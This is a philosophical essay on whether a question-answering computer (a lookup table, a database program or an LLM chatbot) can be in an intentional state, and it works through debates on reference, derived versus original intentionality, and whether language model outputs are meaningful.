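# Can a computer that answers a question truly be in an intentional state?

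## The example and the question

Intentionality is the property of being about something or directed at something. Beliefs and hopes have it, and so, in some sense, do maps, but rocks do not. Philosophers have long argued over what gives a thing this property and whether only minds have it. Computers that answer questions in plain English are a concrete case. Someone types "What is the capital of the United States?" and a computer prints "The capital of the United States is Washington, D.C." The printed sentence seems to refer to a particular city, to be about that city, and to be true. A person who sincerely said the same thing would believe that Washington is the capital, and that belief is an intentional state. Philosophers disagree over whether the computer is in such a state too.

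### Three versions of the program

The printed line doesn't show what produced it. At least three very different programs could have printed it, and an answer to the question about intentional states that looks right for one program may be wrong for another.

The lookup program holds a table of questions and answers, all typed in by a programmer. When the user presses Enter, the program removes capitals and punctuation from the typed line and compares the remaining string with each question in the table. If it finds a match, it copies the corresponding answer to the screen; otherwise, it prints a fixed apology. "Which city is the US capital?" gets the apology unless the programmer included that wording. Nothing in the process treats "United States" as a unit, and the program would run the same way if every answer were gibberish.

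The database program uses a parser to break the question into its grammatical pieces. The parser finds a question word, a relation ("capital of") and a name ("the United States"), and builds a query with a gap in it: `capital_of(?, United_States)`. The program then searches its records for a match, finds `capital_of(Washington_DC, United_States)`, and puts the two names into a sentence template. Many wordings lead to the same query. The program also has a few rules, such as that the capital of a country lies in that country, so it can answer yes to "Is Washington in the United States?" even though no record says so. Editing the one record changes every answer that depends on it, whereas in the lookup table somebody would have to find and correct each row. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, describe a similar system, in which the owners of an encyclopedia move its contents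 into a computer and use its index as the basis for answering questions.

The chatbot is a large language model, a network of simple computing units whose connections carry numerical weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, lay out the steps. The program cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Layer after layer, a mechanism called attention updates each list with information from the other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. At the end the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one, given everything so far:

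$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again, so the answer appears one token at a time. The name of the city appears only after the text reaches "is".

The weights come from two rounds of training. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts them to predict the next token in a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. Posttraining then adjusts them further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. Many chatbots can also consult a search engine, but the one in this example answers from its weights alone. Nobody entered the city and the country as a pair in a table for it to look up.

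In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a much larger version of the lookup program, which holds a conversation by finding the user's words in a store of all possible exchanges and printing the matching reply. Millière and Buckner deny that the language models behind chatbots work this way. The models do memorize some passages word for word, but their capacity to memorize is limited, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

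The programs also differ in how they handle follow-up questions. If the user types "Are you sure?", the lookup program prints its apology and the database program can at best fetch the same record again. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, observe that advanced chatbots defend an answer, give reasons for it, avoid contradicting it in the next line and withdraw it when faced with a good objection. They do this imperfectly, but far better than a clock or a recorded message.

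### Four things that might be about Washington

"Is it intentional?" has no clear answer until someone says what "it" is. The exchange offers four candidates.

One is the sentence on the screen. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) discuss a nearly identical case, in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude answers that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They argue that this string of characters is an English sentence with its ordinary meaning, but they leave aside whether Claude itself means anything by it. On their view, output can be meaningful without any mental states behind it. If they are right, even a complete account of the sentence would leave us knowing very little about the machine.

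The stored record is another candidate. In the lookup program, it is nearly the same as the output, since the right-hand column already holds the finished sentence. The database program keeps a separate record, in a format the user never sees, and uses it to produce the answer. The chatbot has no single line that serves as a record, and whatever corresponds to one is somewhere in the weights and in the numbers that pass through the network while it runs.

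A belief is always somebody's belief, so an intentional state needs a subject, and the computer as a whole is the natural candidate. The philosopher Bernard Williams hesitated over this in 1973. In a passage that Williams and Bayne quote, he described a machine as making assertions but added that the word really belonged in "heavy scare-quotes", because he thought an assertion involves deciding whether to say what one believes.

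Finally, nobody doubts that the people involved have intentional states. The user wants to know something and then believes the answer. The programmer had beliefs about Washington, and perhaps the printed sentence only expresses them. The linguist Bender (2024) suggests something like this for simple devices. A calculator can answer questions it has not been given before, yet she thinks it is probably still best to treat its answers as expressing a group of people's intent to provide accurate results under a system of rules. She extends the idea to an early program that used a database to answer questions about flights. She finds the link between people's intent and the output tenuous for conversational programs such as ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, because an intent to produce engaging, on-topic text is too far removed from what any particular sentence means.

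That thinning is visible across the three versions. The lookup table's author wrote the exact sentence that appears and presumably meant it. The database's author wrote a record and a template, which the program combined. The chatbot's engineers wrote neither, and they may never have thought about the capital.

### Intentionality, intentions and intensionality

In this debate, "intentional" means directed at something, rather than "on purpose". The word comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can have different targets. An intention in the everyday sense, such as a plan to visit Washington, is just one example of intentionality. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, adds that intentions are no more essential to it than beliefs are. The question is therefore whether the computer is in a state directed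 at something, not whether it meant to print the sentence.

Intensionality, with an *s*, is a different concept from intentionality and is a feature of sentences. Normally, a true sentence stays true when one name in it is replaced with another name for the same thing. "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman, so if Cicero was an orator, Tully was. But as Dennett and Haugeland point out, Tom may believe that Cicero denounced Catiline without believing that Tully did. The position after "Tom believes that" is intensional because replacing a name there can make a true sentence false. Similarly, if Tom has no idea where Lincoln was shot, he can believe that Washington is the capital without believing that the city where Lincoln was shot is the capital.

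Some philosophers have taken this failure as the test of intentionality. Speaks doubts that it works in either direction. A sentence saying that the blue line on a map represents a certain river describes a case of aboutness, yet it stays true under any other name for the river. And "mammals are more prone to heart failure than flatworms because they have hearts" doesn't describe aboutness at all, yet it becomes false if "kidneys" replaces "hearts", even though the animals with hearts are the animals with kidneys.

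"The printed name refers to Washington" works like the sentence about the map, because the name also refers to the city where Lincoln was shot, whatever anyone knows about Lincoln. But "The computer believes that Washington is the capital" would have to work like the sentence about Tom. So anyone who infers the second claim from the first seems to be adding that the computer thinks of the city in a particular way.

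Modern discussion of intentionality goes back to Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), which holds that all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality. Speaks takes the two halves of this thesis separately. Itches and pains challenge the claim that all mental states are intentional, because it is hard to say what an itch is about. Words, maps and fuel gauges challenge the claim that only mental states are, because they are plainly about things but are not mental states. Defenders of Brentano usually reply that such things have only derived intentionality, which they owe to the people who use or interpret them, and that only minds have original intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone else's use. Without some such reply, the thesis would count a road sign as a mental state, and the question about the computer would be too easy to answer.

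On the standard analysis, an intentional state has two components, a content and an attitude to that content. The content is what the state represents as being so, for instance that Washington is the capital of the United States. The attitude is the subject's stance towards it. One person believes that Washington is the capital, a quiz contestant who has just given that answer hopes it is, and a suspicious child doubts it. These are three different states with the same content. Speaks notes that this analysis lets one ask separately what makes an inner state a belief and what gives it its content. A computer might have one component without the other. For example, its record could have the right content while nothing in the machine treated that content the way a believer does.

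### Reference, aboutness and truth

Reference, aboutness and truth are different properties, but they are easy to confuse here because the answer about Washington has all three. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for, as between "Washington, D.C." and the city. Aboutness means having a subject matter, and it is broader than reference. Whether a sentence is true depends on the facts about its subject matter.

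Suppose the programmer makes a mistake and the lookup program prints "The capital of the United States is New York." The sentence is false partly because "New York" still refers to New York. Stone and Stojnić draw on the same point in discussing chatbot errors. Anyone who complains that a chatbot has invented a quotation grants that its text means something and that a better text could have matched a real source.

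Suppose the user now asks for the capital of Atlantis, and the chatbot prints "The capital of Atlantis is Poseidonia." No such city exists, but the sentence still has a subject matter, and a different one from a sentence about the capital of El Dorado. Speaks says that the name "Zeus" aims to be about something and fails, but he still counts it as a case of intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland note that believing in Santa Claus and believing in Poseidon are also quite distinct states of mind, although neither has an existing object. Aboutness therefore cannot always be a link to an existing thing.

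Truth can also come about by luck. Williams and Bayne imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out "N'djamena is the capital of Chad". This is true, but the ants assert nothing, and it is doubtful whether the marks are even words. Similarly, if someone shuffled the right-hand column of the lookup program at random, the question about the United States might happen to get its old answer back. A person wrote that answer, so there is a much stronger case that it refers to Washington than that the marks in the sand refer to anything. But it would be a correct answer only by chance.

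### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for the computer is short:

1. The computer's output refers to Washington, is about Washington and is true.
2. Whatever refers to something and is about it has intentionality.
3. A system whose output has intentionality is in an intentional state.
4. So the computer is in an intentional state.

The argument doesn't depend on the answer being true after its first line. The program that prints "New York" would also qualify as being in an intentional state, which is right, since people with false beliefs are in intentional states too. The conclusion follows from the premises if "intentionality" has the same sense in (2) and (3), which is the condition most critics challenge.

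If intentionality is simply aboutness, (2) is close to a definition and hard to deny. Critics of (2) have in mind original intentionality, a stronger kind, and they deny that reference and a subject matter are enough for it. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), a paper on agency and responsibility in language models, distinguishes original from derived intentionality by who the content has meaning for. A thought has meaning for the subject who thinks it, while a system with derived intentionality has only the aboutness that users and other outsiders attribute to it. On the stronger reading, a road sign is a counterexample to (2), because it has reference and a subject matter but only derived intentionality.

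On the weak reading, the problem is instead with (3), which looks false as stated. A printing press can print a sentence about Washington, and a loudspeaker can broadcast it, without either being in an intentional state. A defender of (3) has to say what the computer has that the press lacks, and the three versions suggest different replies. All three give different answers to different questions, but only the database program and the chatbot do much with the parts of a question, and only the chatbot offers reasons when challenged. It is hard to say whether any of these differences is the one a defender of (3) needs.

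In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) compare a library, which is full of sentences about Washington but believes none of them, with a librarian, who has beliefs. They find some evidence that language models are like librarians, because the models appear to introduce new names for things, which is hard to explain as copying from old texts. They don't think having beliefs requires great intelligence, and point out that rabbits and spiders have them.

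A smaller group rejects (1). Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, start from ambiguous words. "Bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they argue that the speaker's intention settles which. They extend the point to every word, arguing that any string of sounds or marks could have meant something else, and they deny that language models have the intentions needed to settle what their words mean. "Washington" on its own would also illustrate their point, since it names a city, a state and a president. If they are right, the chatbot's sentence is neither about the city nor true, although they allow that readers can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from it.

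They aim the objection at the language model. It applies much less to the lookup program, because a person typed that program's answer and meant the city by it. So (1) is most secure for the lookup program, which is also the version for which (4) is hardest to believe.

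## Does the printed sentence refer to Washington?

According to premise (1), the computer's output refers to Washington, is about it and is true. Most of the dispute over this premise concerns reference, because the sentence can hardly be true of the city if the printed name doesn't refer to it. Philosophers often start from an example in Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). An ant crawls across sand and leaves a line that happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, and it wasn't trying to draw anybody. Putnam thought that the line doesn't depict Churchill, although a person could treat it as a picture of him. Likewise, he thought that a trail that happened to spell out Churchill's name wouldn't refer to him.

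So having the right shape isn't enough. The letters on the screen have the shape of a city's name, but so might an ant's trail in the sand, and any difference between them must come from how they got there. The ant would have left the same line if Churchill had never lived, whereas the program would have printed something else if the founders of the capital had called it Franklin. The programmer would have typed "Franklin" into the table, and the chatbot's training text would have used that name. But this dependence can't be the whole answer, because a sunburn depends on the sun without referring to it. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out, causal relations are everywhere, and most effects don't represent their causes.

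### How a name gets its reference

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch associates Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell with an older view that a name refers to whatever fits the information the speaker connects with it. A program would have trouble meeting that condition if the speaker has to know the information, but people don't seem to meet it either.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) describe Luke, a logic student who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence states that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, but Kurt Gödel proved that. When Luke texts the same claim to a friend, he says something false. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits Luke's information, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. Luke therefore refers to Peano, although he knows almost nothing about him and his one substantial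 belief about him is wrong.

Putnam gave a similar example. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, because "beech" still refers to beeches when they use it. Putnam argued that this is partly because ordinary speakers defer to experts, using the word for whatever trees the experts use it for.

The best-known account of how names refer comes from Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980). On this account, someone first names a thing by pointing at it or describing it. Other people pick up the name and pass it on in conversation and in print, forming a chain of uses that leads back to the thing. Each person who receives the name must intend to use it to refer to the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark does not intend this,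 so they do not refer to the emperor when they call the aardvark. A speaker can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman by meeting this condition, even if they cannot say how he differs from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann.

In 1791, the commissioners in charge of building the new capital named it after George Washington. This was itself an aardvark case, since giving a man's name to a town started a new chain. Surveyors, newspapers and schoolteachers have passed the name on ever since. A child on another continent who has heard only that the king of America lives in Washington can ask how far away it is, and the question will be about the right city.

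### From the city to the screen

The chain to the lookup program is short. A programmer learned the city's name, presumably at school, and typed it into the table intending to name that city. This met Kripke's condition before anyone pressed Enter. The program only stored the characters and copied them to the screen. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who are very sceptical about language models, agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful. Carson meant something by the words, and the copier preserved them.

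The database program's author wrote only a record and a template with gaps in it, never the whole sentence. Stone and Stojnić group such programs with bank letters and the automatic signs at railway stations, whose text gets its meaning from the way people designed the system. They mention the puzzle that "you" in a bank's form letter refers to a customer the designers never met. But a billboard that tells passing drivers "Jesus loves you" also addresses strangers, and it involves no computer. A design intention can evidently be general, so the template's author can intend the gap to hold the name of whichever city is in the record, including cities the author has never heard of.

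The database program's link to Washington depends on the people who entered the record and wrote the template, not on the program's own workings. If someone replaced `Washington_DC` with `X17` throughout, the program would go through the same steps. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe a different case, in which a few lines of code print "5009 is a prime number" after checking that no smaller number from 2 upwards divides 5009 evenly. They say that this output means that 5009 is prime because the calculation is a test for being prime. The same explanation doesn't apply to the database program because it runs no test for being a capital.

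The chatbot's chain starts with the same naming and runs through very many writers, each of whom used "Washington" for the city, the state or the general. A company collected their text and trained the network on it until the right token became likely after "The capital of the United States is". The engineers designed this process, but as Stone and Stojnić note, they didn't design the content of particular outputs the way a template's author does. At most, they had the very general intention that the system use words the way its training text does. The writers all met Kripke's condition, but it is much less clear that anything met it at the step from their text to the chatbot.

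### Borrowing a name without intending to

Mandelkern and Linzen start with the common objection that a language model trained only on text has never been in touch with the things its words are meant to stand for. It has never tasted an apple, so its word "apple" could not refer to apples. They reply that the training text consists of words, not just shapes, and that these words have histories leading back to apples and to Peano. Luke's only contact with Peano was a single line of text, and that was enough for him to refer to Peano.

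They end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber where his only contact with the outside is a text screen. Somehow he learns to use it and eventually writes "Get me out of here!" and, like Luke, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our speech community and refers to Peano. This seems right, but readers will probably credit Izzy with intentions just because he is human. The case therefore shows that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, but not that something without any intentions can refer.

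Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge the gap. They say that if reference requires an intention, it can be no more than an implicit tendency to use the word in line with its history, since small children use names successfully without any thoughts about speech communities. They leave open whether language models have even that tendency, and they offer no decisive argument that the models' words refer.

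Koch tries to close the gap while assuming that language models have no mental states at all. He distinguishes between picking up a name and using it later. Later use, he argues, is mostly automatic in people and requires only that they haven't decided to use the name differently, a condition that a language model easily meets. Picking up a name requires more, because something has to ensure that future use will continue past use. An intention does this in people, and Koch says that training does it in a language model by making the model use words as its texts use them. Kripke wanted to exclude people who hear a name and then give it to an aardvark, and building a system that doesn't do this also excludes such cases. Koch accepts that engineers could train a system to deviate from ordinary usage, but says that they don't train language models that way.

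In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, a reply to Koch, Green agrees that the models' words refer but rejects Koch's argument. Green doubts Koch's claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts do. The models learn by building statistical representations of words, which may not be how people learn them, and a person can call a beach ball red while looking at it, which a model without perception cannot do. Green also thinks that the absence of a contrary intention is not enough for a word to refer. If a woman talked about "Barack Obama" and then said she hadn't intended to refer to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she had referred to the former president.

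The complaint about "just the same way" seems to set a stricter standard than Koch's argument needs. The argument requires only that the name keep its reference from the training text to the output, and two users can share a reference while differing in almost everything else. A blind person and a sighted person, for example, can both refer to Washington. Green's point about Obama is harder to dismiss. Koch can reply that the woman's case is strange because people normally have the intentions she lacks, whereas in a model training has already taken the place of those intentions. But this reply helps only if training can substitute for intending, which is the point in dispute.

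Green's own argument relies on the philosopher J. L. Austin's concept of a *phatic act*, which is uttering words as words of a certain vocabulary, arranged according to a certain grammar. Green can perform one by saying "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", even without knowing what it means, so long as he treats the first word as a noun and the second as a verb. The words keep their Swahili meaning when he says them. Dust that settled in the shape of the same letters would contain no words, because grammar played no part in how the pattern formed. Language models are clearly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings.

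The database program does well on this test because it parses questions and fills a template that has a place for a noun, but the lookup program doesn't, because it handles each sentence as an unbroken string. The lookup program's output would have to get its meaning from the phatic act of the programmer who typed it, which is plausible. However, sensitivity to grammar can't explain why a word refers to one thing rather than another. A program could arrange invented nouns and verbs grammatically without referring to anything. "Mbwa" refers to dogs when Green says it because Swahili speakers have long used it for dogs, so his argument seems to depend on the word's history as much as Koch's does.

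Cappelen and Dever take the more radical approach of generalising Kripke's account. They agree with the sceptics that, as it stands, the account doesn't fit SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that rates loan applicants, because the network never named anything and has no intention to use words as others do. They conclude that the account describes how human beings happen to achieve reference and is too narrow as a general theory. They propose finding the more abstract pattern behind the human case and seeing whether machines fit that. For a term like "high risk", they suggest that the naming ceremony has a counterpart in training, when people label thousands of past cases as high or low risk and an algorithm adjusts the network until its ratings match the labels.

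For names, Cappelen and Dever adapt an idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that speakers connect with it. Evans imagined a young man nicknamed Turnip who leaves his village. Years later a stranger arrives, and the villagers take him for Turnip. At first the name still refers to the man who left, but it gradually comes to refer to the newcomer as the villagers gather more information from him. In Cappelen and Dever's version, a system can refer to whatever is the dominant source of a body of information it received in training. Most of what a chatbot's training text contains about "Washington, D.C.", including the mistakes, comes from dealings with the city.

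They acknowledge that abstraction can go too far, since a theory that defined reference only as some relation to the outside world would be uninformative. When several versions of the theory are possible, they choose the one that would give the machine's interpreters the most knowledge. Users who take "Washington, D.C." to mean the city learn what the capital of the United States is, so this criterion supports that reading. A critic could reply that this explains why users should read the name that way but doesn't yet give a reason to think that it refers.

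### The case that a chatbot's words mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against premise (1) on the grounds that words have meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and beliefs, and that language models don't have these.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim about intentions mainly with a story. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is actually a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else can see that, so they naturally take her to mean the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" meant, even though all her listeners find the other reading obvious.

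They extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous by arguing that a speaker must somehow be following one set of conventions rather than another. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about the back of a car in British English, and Sita's intention settles which variety she is speaking. They don't think that intention is sufficient, because Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car in Toronto if she has no reason to expect anyone to understand her. They also don't think the intention has to be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and she has the right implicit intention if the animal concept is part of the thought that leads her to speak.

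Language models lack even these implicit states, they argue, for several reasons:

- The tokenizer cuts text into pieces according to how often strings of characters occur, and the pieces often don't match units of meaning.
- A token gets the same numerical code whatever it means, so "bat" the animal and "bat" the equipment look alike to the model.
- The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers marks them as standing for words.
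- If a model trained to predict tokens has implicit beliefs at all, they are about which tokens tend to go together.

They contrast this with what happens when somebody asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She understands the question, remembers some facts about the subway and says what she believes. A model calculates likely continuations and picks one partly at random, so it may give inconsistent answers to the same question on different days.

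The point about codes holds only for the numbers that enter the first layer, before attention has brought in the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić explain how training separates the two meanings of "racket". The model predicts better if its numbers for "racket" move in one direction near "tennis" and "serve", and in another near "din" and "awful". They also cite experiments that find fine-grained word senses in language models. Human listeners start from the same position, since "bat" sounds the same whichever bat the speaker has in mind. But this doesn't answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper point about the machine's inner states, which is that even if the model has two separate sets of numbers, something has to make one of them stand for an animal.

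They reply to Mandelkern and Linzen that Kripke himself required an intention to defer. A person like Luke defers because reading about Peano gave him a concept of Peano, which then guides his use of the name. If he later called his aardvark "Peano", a different concept would guide him. They add that a general intention to take part in a speech community would not determine which meaning of "bat" a speaker is using, since the community uses both.

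Against Cappelen and Dever, they argue that a language model has no information about people or cities to collect, only information about tokens. They think the theory gives absurd results if it drops the requirement of information and appeals only to a token's dominant source. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and a model has one code for the name. That code may have no dominant source, or its source may be a famous boxer, in which case a bank's chatbot would refer to the boxer whenever it told some other Muhammad his credit score.

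Green considers a model whose training text mentions both Aristotle the philosopher and Aristotle the shipping magnate. He says the name is ambiguous in the model's output. Context will often settle which man it refers to, and where it doesn't, there may be no fact of the matter. He thinks human speakers are also sometimes ambiguous without realizing it. "Washington" could be ambiguous in the same way, but the sentence on the screen contains "D.C." and answers a question about a capital.

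If chatbots' sentences are meaningless, we need to explain why they are useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers supply an *ersatz meaning*. When people read the ant's trail or the chatbot's answer, they in effect pretend that a competent English speaker produced it, and they choose the interpretation that is relevant and likely to teach them something. In practice, this leads them to the same reading as Cappelen and Dever's principle, so the two sides agree on how the user should take the sentence about Washington. They disagree over whether the user is discovering its meaning or making it up.

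### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: chatbots' sentences are meaningful, a meaningful sentence requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that the sentences are meaningful, while Stone and Stojnić reject the requirement of intentions, based on evidence about human beings.

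Their best evidence is slips of the tongue. Someone intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" instead of "cats". The sentence is false, and in a trivia contest the speaker would lose the point even if everyone realized it was a slip. Yet the speaker didn't intend to refer to rats, or even to use that word. In another example, a doctor texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message meant for the doctor's child. A nurse who goes ahead with a patient's test can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

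Stone and Stojnić use the psychology of speech to explain what makes an utterance the word "rats" if the speaker's intention doesn't. When a person speaks, related entries in their mental dictionary compete, mostly unconsciously, and the most active one is selected. That entry determines which word the person utters. It connects to earlier uses of the word, and through them to the word's first introduction. On this view, the aardvark's name is a new word that is spelled like the emperor's. Stone and Stojnić argue that training gives a language model something comparable, so its outputs are English words with their ordinary meanings. A chatbot doesn't have to take part in the conventions of English as people do. They compare it to a chess program, whose output counts as chess moves although the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

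Sita's bat and the slip about rats seem to support different conclusions, but the slip is the better test of whether meaning depends on the word the speaker intended or the word her mind selected. In Sita's case, these are the same word. In the slip they differ, and the meaning is that of the selected word, so a word can have its meaning without an intention to use it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still reply that the person who made the slip knows English and has many implicit beliefs about what "rats" means. The slip therefore doesn't show that a speaker could lack all such attitudes and still produce meaningful words.

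Stone and Stojnić accept that their standard is low. They hold that the words of a conversation mean the same whether they come from a human-like demon, a simple program that stitches together retrieved passages, or a language model. By this standard, all three versions of the program print a sentence that refers to Washington. Almost any account gives that result for the lookup and database programs, because the programmer's intentions can fix the reference. For the chatbot, the result depends on whether a word's history and the process that selected it are enough to fix the reference. The slips suggest that they are, but don't prove it.

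### Copied words and invented names

Lederman and Mahowald, who asked whether language models resemble libraries or librarians, also defend a middle position. A model's sentences could have meaning even if the model, like a library, has no beliefs or intentions. The meaning would derive from the people who wrote the training text, as a photocopy's meaning derives from the original. One difficulty is that chatbots produce sentences that nobody wrote before. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a model preserves *intelligibility*, which a string has if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of the language. Training on intelligible text makes the model produce intelligible text, including new sentences.

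Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the model is sensitive only to statistical patterns. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its members produced text with the same statistics, a model trained on it would end up with the same weights and print the same strings. This is probably correct, but it's less damaging than it sounds. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people there and here could have been in the same internal condition, yet "water" referred to different liquids in the two places. This is what one should expect under externalism, the view that reference depends partly on history outside the speaker's head. Two models with identical weights could likewise print the same string with different meanings,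 because their words came from different communities.

The library view has more trouble explaining new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked the language model GPT-4 to make up a new name for a real historical figure and describe the person under that name. The model wrote about one "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This seems to describe Robespierre, but no earlier writer had called him "Marion Starlight", so the model could not have inherited the reference through a chain of earlier uses. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if the name does refer to him, the model must have intended it to, which is why they take seriously the idea that language models have attitudes.

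Stone and Stojnić answer with an example in which a human plays the same game. A friend who is unsure of French history tries to describe the politician Paul Barras, but gets the facts wrong and writes a description that fits Robespierre. They hold that the text is about Robespierre, whatever the friend intended. Koch similarly allows that a language model could introduce a name by giving a description. Ordinary software also assigns new labels, and nobody supposes that it has intentions. When a clinic's computer gives a patient a random code, the code refers to that patient, presumably because somebody designed the system to assign codes. Nobody designed a chatbot to name Robespierre in particular, so the comparison isn't exact, but it weakens the inference that anything that introduces a new name must have an intention.

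The original question doesn't raise this problem, since the name "Washington, D.C." has a long history of use. A user could raise it by asking for a code name for the capital. The lookup program would print its apology, while the chatbot would supply a name and could keep using it correctly for the rest of the conversation.

### The word's reference and the speaker's

Kripke distinguished what a word refers to from what a speaker refers to by using it. In Green's example, a neighbour wants to draw Green's attention to a wolfhound and says "That deerhound is beautiful". The neighbour refers to the wolfhound, although the word "deerhound" refers to dogs of another breed. The doctor's misdirected text and the slip about rats are further cases in which the words refer to one thing and the speaker to another.

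Premise (1) is about words, as nearly everyone who defends it for chatbots says. Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch, and Stone and Stojnić all set aside whether the machine itself refers to anything. Koch says a model's words might refer without the model referring, or the model might automatically refer to whatever its words refer to. He has some sympathy for the second possibility but doesn't argue for it. Cappelen and Dever have since gone much further, maintaining in a 2025 book that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that knows and wants things. Stone and Stojnić think this claim is unwarranted, and unnecessary if the aim is only to explain why ChatGPT's sentences mean something.

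A sentence can refer to something even if the speaker is not in the corresponding intentional state. When Green says "Mbwa anabweka" without understanding it, the sentence is about a dog and may well be true. But he doesn't thereby believe that a dog is barking, and he may not even know that the sentence is about a dog. Green has many beliefs about other things, yet nobody could infer this one from his words. The words a computer prints are, by themselves, no better evidence that it believes what they say.

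On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the chatbot's sentence could refer to Washington only if the chatbot already had implicit beliefs and intentions, and those would be intentional states. Anyone who accepted this view would therefore have to establish that the chatbot is in an intentional state before using (1) to show it. On the views of Koch, Green, and Stone and Stojnić, (1) is much easier to defend, but only because it requires nothing of the computer's mind. Another argument is then needed to get from the printed words to a state of the computer.

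## Borrowed meaning and meaning of one's own

An almanac also contains the sentence "The capital of the United States is Washington, D.C." The name refers to the city, and the sentence is true and about the city. Nobody thinks the almanac believes it, yet the argument about the computer seems to apply to the almanac too. So something must be wrong with premise (2), that whatever refers to something and is about it has intentionality, or with premise (3), that a system whose output has intentionality is in an intentional state.

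The almanac refutes either (2) or (3), again depending on what "has intentionality" means. If every kind of aboutness counts, it refutes (3). If only original intentionality counts, it refutes (2), because the sentence gets its meaning from people. In that case it is no evidence against (3), which would then apply only to things whose output has original intentionality. Someone could keep both premises by counting every kind of aboutness in (2) but only original intentionality in (3), but then (4), that the computer is in an intentional state, doesn't follow.

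| Sense of "has intentionality" | Premise (2) | Premise (3) | Does (4) follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any aboutness, in both premises | True | False, because of the almanac | Yes |
| Original intentionality, in both premises | False, because of the almanac | Not refuted | Yes |
| Any aboutness in (2), original in (3) | True | Not refuted | No |

If it seems wrong to say that an almanac has output, the printing press can serve as the example instead.

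On the strong reading, (2) is also false of sentences that people write. Dennett and Haugeland explain the usual view with the sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba", which is about Napoleon because people who have beliefs about him use it to communicate. On this view, sentences are like prosthetic extensions of their users' minds. When a geography teacher writes the name of the capital on the blackboard, the chalk marks have derived intentionality and only the teacher's belief has the original kind. The strong reading therefore makes (2) false of the teacher's sentence, even though the teacher has the belief. So the almanac defeats the argument without showing that (4) is false. To find out whether (4) is true, we have to look at the computer's own states instead of its sentences.

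### Original, derived and as-if

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle compares three remarks. "I am now thirsty" can literally describe a person's desire to drink. "My lawn is thirsty" is a metaphor for grass that hasn't been watered in a week. "In French, 'j'ai grand soif' means 'I am very thirsty'" is literally true, but it describes a sentence, which has this meaning only because French speakers use it that way. In Searle's terms, the person has intrinsic intentionality and the French sentence has derived intentionality. The lawn has only *as-if* intentionality, which he doesn't count as a kind of intentionality.

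Searle regards intrinsic intentional states as biological features of the brain, as real as digestion, and thinks that both people and higher animals have them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, he holds that the meaning of language depends on this more basic, biological intentionality.

John Haugeland contrasts original with derivative intentionality. "Original" implies only that the meaning doesn't come from somewhere else, whereas "intrinsic" suggests that a thing would have it in any surroundings. An externalist can therefore accept that a thought's meaning is original but deny that it is intrinsic. On Putnam's Twin Earth, a thought is about a different liquid because of what is in the lakes, but nobody has given the thought its meaning. Haugeland also seems to set a higher standard than Searle. The philosopher Thomas Powers reads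 him as saying that a thing with original intentionality must be able to think about things such as its own thoughts, other people's thoughts, or the difference between truth and error. A dog might well fail this test, although it has intentional states on Searle's view.

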